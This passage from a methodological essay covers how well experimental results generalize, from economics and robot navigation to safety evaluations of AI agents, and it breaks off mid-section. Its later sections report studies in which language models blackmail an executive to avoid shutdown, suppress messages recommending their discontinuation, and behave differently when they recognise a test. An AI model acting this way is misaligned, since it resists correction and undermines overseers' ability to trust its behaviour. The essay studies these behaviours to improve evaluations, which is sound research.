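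Camerer reanalysed the data where the laboratory and market seemed most closely matched and used different statistical tests, which made some of the results only marginally significant. Al-Ubaydli and List object that this discards much of the data. They also say that Camerer rarely used those tests in other papers, but that has no bearing on whether the tests were suitable. The objection about discarded data is stronger, since a smaller sample will often make a clear result marginal. But the reanalysis shows that the evidence against generalizing from the laboratory is weaker in the closest comparison than in the whole dataset.

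Much of the dispute comes from asking different questions about the same dealers. The laboratory results were a poor guide to the quality of the cards dealers sold in the field, but they may still have been right that dealers offer better cards for higher prices, at least when their reputation is at stake. Even if the quality had matched exactly, that would not show that dealers had the same motive in the laboratory and the field. Similarly, a coding agent could leave the tests unchanged in both an experiment and deployment, but for different reasons. A change that affected only one of those reasons would then make its behavior differ between the two settings.

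Camerer also argues that experimenters can make almost any feature of a laboratory match the field, except that someone is observing. Al-Ubaydli and List reply that people still choose whether to take part. They cite a study by Slonim and colleagues, who began with 892 economics students and found that those who later came to a laboratory experiment had less money to spend, more free time and more interest in economics. AI models don't volunteer, but researchers prefer models they can download, which skews the sample in a similar way.

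### The same people inside and outside the laboratory

Coppock and Green excluded studies that only measure how generous people are, because they wanted to study the effects of a change. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) examined the excluded kind of measure in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, testing whether people who are generous in economic games are also generous elsewhere.

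Researchers recruited 363 people in London for three sessions in one week. In the second session, participants played seven games for money. In one, they divided £10 with a stranger; in another, they could pay into a fund that the researchers doubled and split among the players. After the third session, the researchers paid each participant in notes and small coins. Just outside the laboratory, a research assistant asked for help carrying boxes to the basement, asked to borrow a phone, or asked for a donation to one of two charities or to the laboratory. Each person faced one of these five requests and didn't know it was part of the study.

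Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez calculated 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside the laboratory. Only one was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. The games also had little connection with people's reports of their own past good deeds. Yet most decisions in the games were correlated with one another, so people were fairly consistent inside the laboratory. The consistency that Brown and Young found in agents across 276 toy mazes with coloured shapes is likewise no evidence that the agents' preference extends outside the mazes.

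The samples were small, with 44 to 73 people in each situation. With 50 people, a true correlation of 0.14 would be statistically significant only about one time in six, so a single nonsignificant result is weak evidence that no correlation exists. But if all 48 correlations had really been 0.14, about eight should have been significant. The study is therefore good evidence against a strong general link between these games and generosity outside the laboratory, but weak evidence about any particular game.

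The 0.14 is the average correlation from earlier studies, which Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez reviewed in the published version of their paper. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) report it in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, where they also report that 39.7% of the earlier correlations were significant. Even 0.14 may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish positive results.

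Wang and Navarro-Martinez then tried to improve the prediction by changing the game. In their field situation, a woman with a collection bucket asked participants for a donation as they crossed a university square. They used four versions of a game in which a player decides how much of about €5 to give away.

| Version of the game | Correlation with donations in the square |
|---|---|
| Give to another participant | 0.21 |
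| Give to a charity | 0.18 |
| Give earned money to a charity | 0.58 |
| Hand earned money to a collector in person | 0.65 |

Making the recipient a charity did not change the correlation, although the recipient was an obvious difference between the game and the square. The correlation rose most when participants had to earn the money by typing strings of characters. Before that, people gave away the experimenters' money freely, including many who later gave nothing in the square. The final increase, to 0.65, was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers added the features in a fixed order, so earned money might have mattered less without the charity.

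A few weeks later, the participants received an email about volunteering. None of the changes to the game made it better at predicting who showed interest. The redesign had improved the game as a test of whether people would give coins to a collector, but not as a test of generosity. Similarly, copying features of one deployment into a toy environment could improve predictions about how an AI agent behaves in that deployment without improving predictions about any other.

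### The robots that slid along the walls

Navigation researchers can run an identical policy in a simulator and on a real robot, as Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) did in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. Their small wheeled robot receives the distance and direction to a target. It can turn 30 degrees left or right, move forward 25 centimetres, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the target. The researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in a real room in three layouts and scanned each layout to build a virtual copy. They then tested nine policies, all trained in simulation, in 405 runs in the room and 405 in the virtual copies.

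The correlation between success in the simulated copy of the room and success in the real room was 0.18. Nearly every policy reached the target almost every time in the simulation, but success rates varied widely in the real room. A test that almost every agent passes, such as a maze with the cheese in its usual corner, cannot be used to rank them.

The simulator made navigation easier than it is in reality because a virtual robot that hit an obstacle slid along its surface, as characters do in many video games. The policies had learned to use this as a shortcut. The simulator also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, so a slide around an obstacle could count as a path through it. The real robot stops when it touches something, so policies that relied on sliding failed badly.

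Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off and ran the nine policies through the copy again. The correlation for success rose to 0.844. They also used a score that rewards short routes as well as success, and its correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875. Two of the policies illustrate the change:

| | Original simulator | Sliding turned off | Real room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with a depth camera | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
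| Policy that estimates depth from colour images | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

The original simulator made the two policies look equally good. The corrected one put the right policy clearly ahead, though it underestimated both.

Of the 36 possible pairs of the nine policies, the original simulator put nine in the wrong order on the route score, and the corrected one still got five wrong. Even that improvement is probably somewhat overstated. The researchers tried sliding on and off with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements and kept the combination that best matched the room, but they did not then test it on new policies or in another real room. With only nine policies, the 95% interval around 0.844 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.97.

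The simulator settings that best matched reality had no random movement error, even though real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues conclude that their model of the error was probably wrong. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong and colleagues (2022) argued more broadly against realism for its own sake. They trained navigation policies for three different legged robots and found that policies from less detailed simulators did better in the real world. Detailed physics slowed the simulator, so the policies got less training in the same time, and they also adapted to inaccuracies in the simulated physics. A simple model of movement based on data from the real robots worked better. A toy environment's simplicity is therefore a defect only when the agent relies on something the environment gets wrong, as it did with sliding.

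The policy's design also affects how much performance drops outside the simulator. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022), Gervet and colleagues sent robots to find household objects in six unfamiliar homes. A method that used a single network to turn camera images directly into movements succeeded 77% of the time in simulation but 23% in the homes, largely because real images looked different from simulated ones. Another method, which used separate parts to recognise objects, build a map and choose where to go, succeeded 90% of the time in the homes, so the same correction to simulator results would not have been accurate for both methods.

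People's navigation performance seems to carry over reasonably well from a video game to city streets. *Virtual navigation tested on a mobile app is predictive of real-world wayfinding navigation performance* (Coutrot et al., 2019) tested 49 people in the game Sea Hero Quest and on the streets of London or Paris. Those who found their way better in the game also tended to do so in the city, and the relationship was stronger for harder levels. Men did better on average in both settings, but as with goal-setting, the effect was smaller in the field (0.59 standard deviations, compared with 0.89 in the game).

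### From people and robots to the goals of AI agents

The navigation studies all measure skill. Kadian and colleagues gave the robot its target as a distance and a direction, and the target was the same in the room as in the simulator. The robots that failed did so because a method of reaching it that worked in the simulator did not work in the room. These studies help a judge estimate whether an agent will still be able to do something in a new setting, but they don't measure how often an agent that seeks the corner in one setting will seek it in another.

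The robot studies also tested the same policy in both settings, and the economists compared the same people, or at least similar people. Going from a maze-trained network to a coding agent changes the agent as well as the setting. The record is more relevant when researchers test a language model in a text grid and a company then deploys that same model, because only the setting changes. Even then, using rates from human psychology means extrapolating from people to AI models, and nobody has established that laboratory findings carry over equally well for both.

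With that caution, Mitchell's figures can still serve as a starting estimate for claims about direction. Suppose a grid experiment finds that adding a deadline to the prompt makes a language model slightly more likely to pursue a proxy. A judge thinks there is an 80% chance that the effect is real in the grid. About 77% of small laboratory effects kept their direction in the field, and if the effect isn't real, the direction in deployment is a coin toss. The chance that the deadline pushes the same way in deployment is then

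0.8 × 0.77 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.72

Ninety-seven percent of large effects kept their direction, so the same calculation gives 0.88 for a large effect. Repeating the grid experiment with more seeds and prompts could raise the 80%, but it would not affect the 77%, which depends on whether results hold outside the grid.

The judge should then adjust the estimate for known differences. If the deployed model can edit its own deadline and the model in the grid could not, the agent may respond to the deadline in a way that was impossible in the grid, and 0.72 is too high. If the experiment already used the company's own prompts and tools, 0.72 may be too low. If the grid result comes from a small network trained only on mazes, the record contains no figure to replace the 77%.

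## Test across many environments and measure what changes behaviour

A judge who uses the 77% figure from human psychology is guessing from data on people how well an agent's behaviour carries over to a new setting. Researchers can measure this directly by running the agent in many environments. Running it many times in the same environment is easier, but only shows how consistently it behaves there.

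If a mouse runs to the empty corner in 700 of 1,000 runs in one maze, its true rate there is very likely between 67% and 73%. In another maze, where a long wall screens off the corner, the rate might be 30%. The 1,000 runs provide no information about that rate because the walls were the same every time.

### Five mazes or fifty

Say the researchers want the average rate at which an agent goes to the corner, over all the mazes that a level generator can produce. They pick m mazes at random and run the agent n times in each. The standard error, roughly the typical gap between their estimate and the true average, is

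SE = √(σ²/m + p(1 − p)/(mn))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the agent's rate across mazes, and p is its rate within a maze. The first term comes from chance in which mazes the researchers drew, and the second from chance in the individual runs. More runs per maze shrink only the second term.

With 5,000 runs to spend, σ = 0.20 and p = 50%, five mazes of 1,000 runs each give

√(0.04/5 + 0.25/5,000) = √0.00805 ≈ 0.090

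and fifty mazes of 100 runs each give

√(0.04/50 + 0.25/5,000) = √0.00085 ≈ 0.029

| Mazes | Runs in each | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.200 | Unknown |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.090 | ±25 points |
| 50 | 100 | 0.029 | ±6 points |
| 500 | 10 | 0.011 | ±2 points |

The interval for five mazes is so wide partly because the researchers must also estimate σ from only five rates. With one maze they can't estimate σ at all. A million runs in each of the five mazes would still leave the standard error at 0.089.

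Treating 5,000 runs in five mazes as 5,000 independent observations gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points and an interval of ±1.4 points. That interval is about right for those five mazes but far too narrow for mazes in general.

Building a new environment usually costs more than running the agent again in an existing one. If an environment costs as much as c runs, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to run the agent about √(c × p(1 − p)/σ²) times in each. A generated maze costs almost nothing, so a few runs are enough. An office scene that takes a person days to write might cost as much as 10,000 runs, so the formula gives 250 runs per scene. Thousands of runs per environment are hard to justify just to estimate an average rate, though measuring how several factors change that rate takes more runs.

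### What the environments are a sample of

Psychologists have made the same mistake with the items they show people. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) gives the example of implicit attitude tests, in which participants see photographs of particular African American and White people. The researchers want to draw conclusions about reactions to the two groups, but their analysis seldom accounts for the possibility of using other photographs. Their results therefore hold for new participants who see the same photographs, but may not hold for new photographs. The remedy is to treat the photographs as a random sample too, so that variation between them widens the interval, as σ does for the mazes.

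In 1947, Brunswik suggested that sampling situations might matter more than sampling people, because people are probably much more alike than situations are (quoted in Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*). The case is stronger for AI agents, since every run of a given model uses the same network.

In 1944 Brunswik tried the idea on a graduate student. According to Hoffrage and Hertwig, someone interrupted her at intervals during her ordinary day, on the street, on campus, in the laboratory and at home, and asked what stood out most to her at that moment. Brunswik conceded that the sample might not represent life perfectly, but thought it more representative and more varied in size, distance and colour than any laboratory design could be. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*,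 also count a looser version of the method as representative, in which researchers create artificial items that preserve the properties of the real environment.

A random sample supports conclusions only about the collection it was drawn from. Testing on fifty of the CoinRun training layouts would have produced a precise and nearly perfect success rate, without showing what would happen when the coin moved. The same limit applies to the 276 mazes with coloured shapes. Hogarth likewise argues that in economics, tests in abstract environments generalize only to "abstract realities", which may have nothing to do with the realities people face.

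### Choosing environments on purpose

Researchers often have no list of situations to sample from. For example, a company that has not yet released a coding agent has no record of users' requests. Researchers can instead choose environments that differ in the ways most likely to matter, which political scientists call purposive variation. The set might include short and long tasks, agents working alone and in teams, and tests that the agent can and can't edit. Researchers then check whether the factor they are studying changes behaviour in the same direction in each environment.

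In an invented study, researchers test in five environments whether a deadline makes an agent more likely to pursue a proxy. Each environment yields a p-value, the probability of seeing an increase at least as large as the observed one if the deadline had no effect there. To test whether the deadline has the predicted effect in at least r of K environments, the researchers multiply the r-th smallest p-value by K − r + 1. Working up from r = 1, they replace any result that is lower than the previous one with the previous one.

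| Claim | p-value | Multiply by | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.005 |
| At least 2 of 5 | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.010 | 3 | 0.030 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 0.020 | 2 | 0.040 |
| All 5 | 0.300 | 1 | 0.300 |

Doubling the fourth smallest p-value allows for chance results. If only three of the effects were real, each of the other two environments could still produce a low p-value by chance. The fourth smallest p-value could be no lower than the smaller of those two, so doubling it accounts for both chances. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the researchers can claim that the deadline has the predicted effect in at least four of the five environments.

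To extend this to deployment, researchers have to assume that the effect there lies between the smallest and largest of the five effects. Under that assumption, if all five are positive, the effect in deployment is too. The invented study doesn't show that all five are positive, because the effect in the fifth environment might be negative, and the effect in a deployment resembling it might be negative too. Researchers can make the assumption more plausible by including some environments where they expect a weaker effect than in deployment and others where they expect a stronger one.

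The assumption can fail even if every environment gives the same sign. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) show how in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, using two sites that differ in two ways at once. To apply this to agents, suppose a deadline raises the rate of shortcuts by 2 percentage points when one agent does a short task and by 14 points when a team does a long task. The longer task and the team together add 12 points to the effect, but the data don't show how much each contributes. If the team adds 30 points and the longer task subtracts 18, the deadline would lower the rate by 16 points for one agent on a long task (2 − 18), although it raised the rate in both tests.

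Boyarsky and colleagues deal with this by stating a limit on how much each cause can matter and working out what follows. In the invented study, if neither task length nor the presence of other agents can add or subtract more than 10 points, length must contribute between 2 and 10, and the effect on a lone agent with a long task lies between 4 and 12. The conclusion depends on the limit, which is stated openly so critics can dispute it. Extra runs would measure the original effects of 2 and 14 more precisely but could not separate the two causes. A third test, with one agent on a long task, would show the effect of length directly. The same problem arises in their main application, experiments with small loans in six countries, where the sites supply at most five independent comparisons, too few to separate the effects of nine features of the lending environment.

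Another objection is that the environments may not measure the same thing. Slough and Tyson (2025) prove in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication* that comparing signs is informative about external validity only if the studies make the same comparison and measure the outcome in the same way. Otherwise, a difference in sign might come from the study designs. Adding more mismatched studies reduces random error but makes this problem worse. If one environment counts edits to the tests and another counts unfinished repairs, a deadline might reduce test edits and increase unfinished repairs without changing what the agent pursues.

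This standard is very strict, though it's easier to meet with software than with people in different countries. A researcher can insert the same sentence about a deadline into fifty tasks and apply the same check to each. But tasks varied enough to be interesting tend to be harder to check in the same way, so researchers have to trade off variety against a common check.

Choosing the sites expected to be most informative may not work better than choosing sites at random. *AExGym* (2024), a set of benchmarks for designing experiments, includes a task based on the same kind of loan data, in which the experimenter observes a few sites and predicts whether the effect is positive or negative at the rest. Random selection led to more correct predictions than a standard method for choosing the most informative sites. This result comes from a single dataset, but it is a reason to pick test situations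 at random wherever a list of them exists.

### Mapping a space of experiments

Almaatouq and colleagues want researchers to go further and write down every way experiments on a question could differ. Each difference is a dimension of a space, and each possible experiment is a point in it. They complain that researchers usually change one or two factors, fix everything else by habit, and publish results that nobody can combine. For instance, a century of studies on whether groups outperform individuals has produced conflicting answers and no record of the designs that would reconcile them.

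Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. With D dimensions that each take two values, there are 2ᴰ possible experiments, which is 256 for eight dimensions and over a million for 20. Almaatouq and colleagues think the question about groups might need more than 50 dimensions. They propose running a small random selection of experiments, fitting a statistical model that predicts the result at every other point, and using the model to choose the next batch. The results of each new batch then test the model's predictions. If two experiments at the same point give different results, the map is probably missing a dimension.

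*Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a game in which players choose how much to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. Some versions let players pay to punish others. The researchers varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants. Depending on those features, punishment's effect on players' welfare ranged from a 43% improvement to a 44% reduction. MIT Sloan (2026), the business school where two of the researchers worked, calls the study the first empirical demonstration of the approach.

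A team that studied only one version of the game could have found either result and supported it with a large sample. The 360 conditions averaged about 20 people each, so chance may have exaggerated the extremes somewhat, but it seems unlikely to have produced the whole range.

Critics doubt that researchers can start by mapping the possible experiments. Vandekerckhove, in *Commensurability engineering is first and foremost a theoretical exercise*, argues that researchers need a theory before they can say which experiments are comparable. For example, an agent might read that a user will check its emails, or that a second reviewer will look at the same files. Whether these are the same amount of oversight depends on a theory of why oversight matters. Others worry that mapping one family of experiments commits a field to it before anyone knows whether a different kind would be better. Holleman,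 Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Representative Design*, offer Brunswik's approach as the more realistic alternative.

Holleman and colleagues' alternative has an advantage when someone needs a rate for a particular deployment. Most points in a large space correspond to situations that never arise, so an average over all of them doesn't describe any real workload. A map of the space is more useful for learning which factors matter and which of them reverse one another's effects. It also suits studies of AI agents better than studies of people, because a researcher can run a language model in thousands of conditions without recruiting anyone.

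### Twelve factors and eleven office scenes

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran a large study of this kind, *Propensity Inference*, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They built 11 environments that each gave a language model a chance to engage in "unsanctioned behaviour", their term for actions people would disapprove of. In one, the model sorts a chief executive's messages and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, it filters spam and can discard a security alert about an AI. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 among the newest.

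They varied 12 factors independently in nearly every environment. Six were "strategic", meaning they should matter to an agent that is scheming. The other six included instructions about conduct and details such as the date.

| Factor | What changed |
|---|---|
| Goal instruction | The system prompt gave the model a mission, such as putting business results first |
| Goal conflict | Company messages announced a strategy that clashed with the model's goal |
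| Threat | Documents discussed shutting the model down |
| Oversight | The user said they would check the model's work |
| Efficacy | The unsanctioned action would or would not achieve its purpose |
| Independence | The prompt told the model to act alone or to consult people |
| Date | The scene took place in one of eight months |

Their statistical model gives the probability of unsanctioned behaviour as

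P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

Each F is the setting of one factor, c is the amount that setting adds, and b is the starting level. When Järviniemi and colleagues pool their data, they give each pairing of a model with an environment its own b but keep the c values the same throughout. The analysis can therefore estimate how much a goal conflict adds even if some environments provoke far more misconduct than others.

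Each factor multiplies the odds of the behaviour. A 5% rate is odds of 1 to 19, so a factor that doubles the odds makes them 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. The same factor would raise a 50% rate to about 67%. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer this to counting percentage points because going from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than going from 50% to 54%.

They study changes mainly because a rate alone has too many possible explanations. Suppose a model resists being shut down in a scene that researchers wrote to produce resistance. It might have a general tendency to preserve itself, or a carefully written scene might be able to push it into almost anything. Removing the threat while leaving the opportunity to interfere helps separate these explanations. A low rate is just as ambiguous. A model that never interferes with a shutdown may care less about its survival, or it may have learned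 to leave alone any process that people have set up. These would lead to different behaviour when the threat to the model looks nothing like a shutdown.

Their data also show that the rate of unsanctioned behaviour in one environment is a poor guide to the rate in another. Averaged over models, the rate ranged from 5% of runs in one environment to 51% in another, with a standard deviation of about 0.18, close to the 0.20 in the maze example. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 89% of runs in one version of an office email scene and in none of 1,448 runs in another. If the 11 environments were a random sample of some larger collection, the average rate for that collection would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, despite more than 600,000 runs. This understates the uncertainty, because the 11 environments are variations on six scenarios.

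The directions of the effects were more stable. Where there was a clear effect, goal instructions and goal conflicts increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases, as the researchers had expected. Prompt instructions, such as telling the model to consult people, also changed behaviour in the expected direction fairly consistently. The effects of threats were less consistent, and those of oversight were the least consistent.

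The 92% leaves out every combination of model and environment where the effect was too small or uncertain to detect. Clear effects seldom have the wrong sign by chance, so including the rest would probably lower the figure. It therefore can't replace the 77% from human psychology, which covers small effects whether or not they were clear. It also wouldn't meet Slough and Tyson's standard, since each environment had its own definition of misconduct and often its own way of presenting a factor. Still, accidental differences in design would be more likely to make the signs disagree than agree.

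In four of the environments, it was unclear whether the model did anything wrong. In one, the user tells the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models often asked for clarification instead, which counted as unsanctioned. In another, the one with the 51% rate, the model has to review transcripts for cheating. Many models failed to read them all, which looks more like a lapse of ability or effort than a goal. When Järviniemi and colleagues dropped all four environments, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models, although the directions of the effects stayed about as consistent. The effect sizes are therefore much less reliable than the directions, even within a single study.

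The most interesting result for attributing goals to agents is that efficacy had only a slight effect on the models' behaviour. An agent that misbehaves to bring about an outcome should mostly stop when misbehaving can't achieve it, just as a corner-seeking mouse that can see the whole board should give up on a corner that is walled off. Järviniemi and colleagues take the small effect as some evidence that the more conspicuous parts of the story influenced the models more than the consequences did.

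The models may simply have missed the information about efficacy. The goal conflict took up several paragraphs of company messages, but the information about efficacy could be as slight as a calendar entry showing that two people would meet later that day, which made withholding an email between them pointless. A model that missed the entry would behave the same way in both versions. The researchers did not systematically measure what the models believed about the consequences of their actions. Researchers could test this better by stating the consequence as prominently as the conflict and asking the model afterwards what it expected to happen.

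### Tuning a scene until the agent misbehaves

Järviniemi and colleagues found that their first versions of these environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they rewrote the environments until it appeared, in some cases after about a dozen attempts. They think this practice is common in research on misaligned AI, and it creates a risk of what they call circular analysis. A researcher tunes a scene until the agent misbehaves, changes one detail, sees the misbehaviour fall, and concludes that the detail had caused it.

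Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of runs whatever the scene contains. A researcher writes 20 versions of a scene in which the company threatens to replace the agent, and runs each 40 times. A version produces two cases of misbehaviour on average, but there is a 63% chance that at least one produces five or more. If the researcher picks a version that produced five, removes the threat and runs it another 40 times, the most likely result is about two cases. The rate appears to fall from 12.5% to 5%. Although the threat had no effect, it looks as though the agent was protecting itself.

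Fresh runs of the chosen version with the threat still in it would expose that mistake, but not a subtler one. After a dozen rewrites, the wording may produce the misbehaviour only in combination with the rest of that scene, and then almost any alteration would reduce it. Removing the threat would lower the rate, but changing the company's name might lower it too.

As a precaution, the researchers tuned each environment on random combinations of the 12 factors and on randomly chosen models, so that a rewrite had to raise the average rate across many versions. There is no particular reason to expect an environment tuned this way to fail when the threat disappears.

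The precaution was incomplete because they sampled some settings more often than others. Goal conflict was present in 75% of runs, and the unsanctioned action would have worked in 85%. Rewrites therefore had more chances to succeed in those versions, which would exaggerate the effects of both conflict and efficacy. Järviniemi and colleagues mention this bias and doubt that it is a major problem. It gives some reason to discount the size of conflict's effect, but it can't explain why efficacy mattered so little, because it would make efficacy look more important.

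Random combinations also don't make the scenes typical of real work. Järviniemi and colleagues write that their measures "address issues of construct validity, but do not touch on ecological validity". They selected environments that produced misbehaviour, which may have led the models to play a role, and some models visibly recognised that they were being tested. A model might be much more or less sensitive to a goal conflict in these scenes than when handling ordinary email.

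They describe a better analysis, which would treat each environment as one draw from a wider range. Thousands of runs in a single scene would then count as one observation of how strongly a model responds to a factor. They did not use this analysis because it would have needed many more environments than they could build. The main difficulty was finding scenes in which all 12 factors made sense. They suggest, among other options, having language models simulate the environments, which takes far less work but may give less structured, lower-quality results. Several hundred simulated scenes would greatly reduce the error from having too few environments. However, they would still be a sample of the office scenes that a language model writes, and an agent's real users might ask for something else.

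## Replay real work that the agent does not recognise as a test

Even several hundred varied scenes could mislead researchers if the agent behaved differently because it recognised them as tests. People sometimes do this. In the sharing game, fewer players gave money once the experimenter could not tell who had given what. A maze-trained mouse can't do this, because it has never been anywhere but the maze, but language models have read a great deal about AI and how people test it. Evaluation awareness is an agent's recognition that it is being tested, whether it says so unprompted or only when asked.

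### Blackmail and the belief that a scene is real

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave language models access to a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down, so the model could blackmail him to stay in operation. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real and 6.5% of those where it said the scenario was a test.

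If believing the scene is real causes the difference in blackmail rates, the measured rate depends heavily on how convincing the scene is. A model that believed the scene was real half the time would use blackmail in about 31% of runs, and one that believed it a tenth of the time would do so in about 11%, although both might behave identically in a real mailbox.

But nobody randomly assigned the model's belief about whether the scenario was real. Careful reasoning may make the model more likely both to notice that the scenario is contrived and to reject blackmail. The model might also lean towards blackmail first and then call the scenario real because it makes more sense that way. The instruction raised the possibility of a test, which may have changed behaviour in every run.

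*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) comes closer to an experiment on belief. It reruns the blackmail scene on a specially trained version of Qwen3.6-27B and adds to some prompts a statement that the mailbox is a live company account. The model resorted to blackmail in 13 of 120 runs without the statement, and in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 with it, depending on where in the prompt it appeared. Differences that small could be chance. Without the statement, the model mentioned a test in only 5 of 120 runs, so there was little suspicion to remove. The result therefore doesn't show what caused the gap in Opus 4.

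Believing that a situation is artificial can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, and described its target as a simulated persona. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a model's belief that its targets are simulated from its belief that someone is checking its conduct. A test could overstate the model's misconduct in real use in the first case, because the model may see no harm in attacking simulated targets, and understate it in the second, because the model may behave better than usual.

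The researchers also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2%. Three later Anthropic models tried this in at most 1% of runs, but they suspected an alignment test much more often. The researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much comes from better recognition of tests.

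### What gives a test away

In many current safety tests, a second language model plays the user and makes up the results of the agent's tool calls. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish two ways such a test can look artificial. The environment may be unconvincing, for instance because the tools are suspiciously convenient, or the task may be one the model would seldom meet in ordinary use.

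To test the environment separately from the task, the researchers took tasks that their colleagues had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and reran them in an imitation of Claude Code. They then asked three Claude models to tell these runs from the real ones. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. However, the models could still recognise a test in the same imitation when the scenario gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, and their reasoning often mentioned the high stakes.

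Imitating deployment more closely can't make an unusual task ordinary, so the model may still suspect a test. But if a real task of that kind would also make the model suspicious, its suspicion in the test is realistic, and removing it would make the test less like deployment. Researchers can take both the tasks and their surroundings from real use instead of guessing which are typical.

### How deployment simulation works

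*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model and cuts each conversation off after the chosen message. The unreleased model then writes the next answer. The team uses an automated audit to search the answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and fixed grading prompts to count the familiar kinds. It freezes these counts as a forecast. After the release, it applies the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

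They write the forecast as

r_c(X → Y)

which is the share of answers showing behaviour c when model X continues conversations that users began with model Y. The forecast for GPT-5.4 used conversations with GPT-5.2, so it was r_c(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2).

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It includes only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and coding agents, which the team studied separately.

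Replays looked much less like tests than OpenAI's other evaluations did. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed each finished conversation to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it was a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and, separately, for any reasoning about graders or oversight.

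| | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

The fresh copy classified 98.9 to 100% of runs as tests in every group of traditional evaluations, including ordinary mathematics and coding benchmarks. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In the tests for cheating, the original model almost never mentioned an alignment test, although the fresh copy recognised every run as a test. Researchers who only read a model's reasoning could therefore badly underestimate what it can recognise.

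It is not very surprising that 5.38% and 5.12% are so close, because a replay opens with a real conversation and differs only in the last answer, so the fresh copy reads much the same kind of text in both cases. The classification also measures what a model can detect when asked, which may differ from what the original model believed as it wrote its answer.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual tests reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and they cover nine kinds of forbidden content. Over three releases, that gives 27 changes in rate to predict, 13 of them at least 1.5-fold. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 changes (92%), and the usual tests predicted seven (54%). Three of the usual tests' six misses were on extremist content, where every model had scored zero, so the tests could not predict a change in either direction. On the 14 smaller changes,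 replay was right eight times and the usual tests nine times, which is close to guessing.

Nine of the 13 larger changes came from releases the team analysed in retrospect. The other four came from GPT-5.4, for which the team registered its forecasts before seeing the results. The replay forecasts were right on all four, compared with two for the usual tests. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the replay system and registered new ones on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

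A harder rival to beat is the assumption that nothing will change. Anyone can forecast that GPT-5.4 will misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did, without running a single replay. The team scored each forecast p with

L = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where K is the number of real answers that showed the behaviour and N is the number of answers checked. A lower score is better. Replay beat the no-change forecast on 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study provides no evidence of an overall gain.

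Williams and colleagues point out that replay was more accurate than a forecast of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. This is weak support for replay, because these behaviours were selected for having changed, so a forecast of no change had to be wrong by at least 1.5-fold for each of them. Before a release, nobody knows which behaviours will change that much. Replay was more accurate for only three of the nine behaviours that changed less.

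OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. Most of that correlation probably arises because some behaviours are always far more common than others. The published rates for GPT-5.4 alone give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the no-change forecast. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both, the same figure that the paper gives for its forecasts as a whole.

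These averages conceal some large successes and failures. The rates below are per 100,000 answers.

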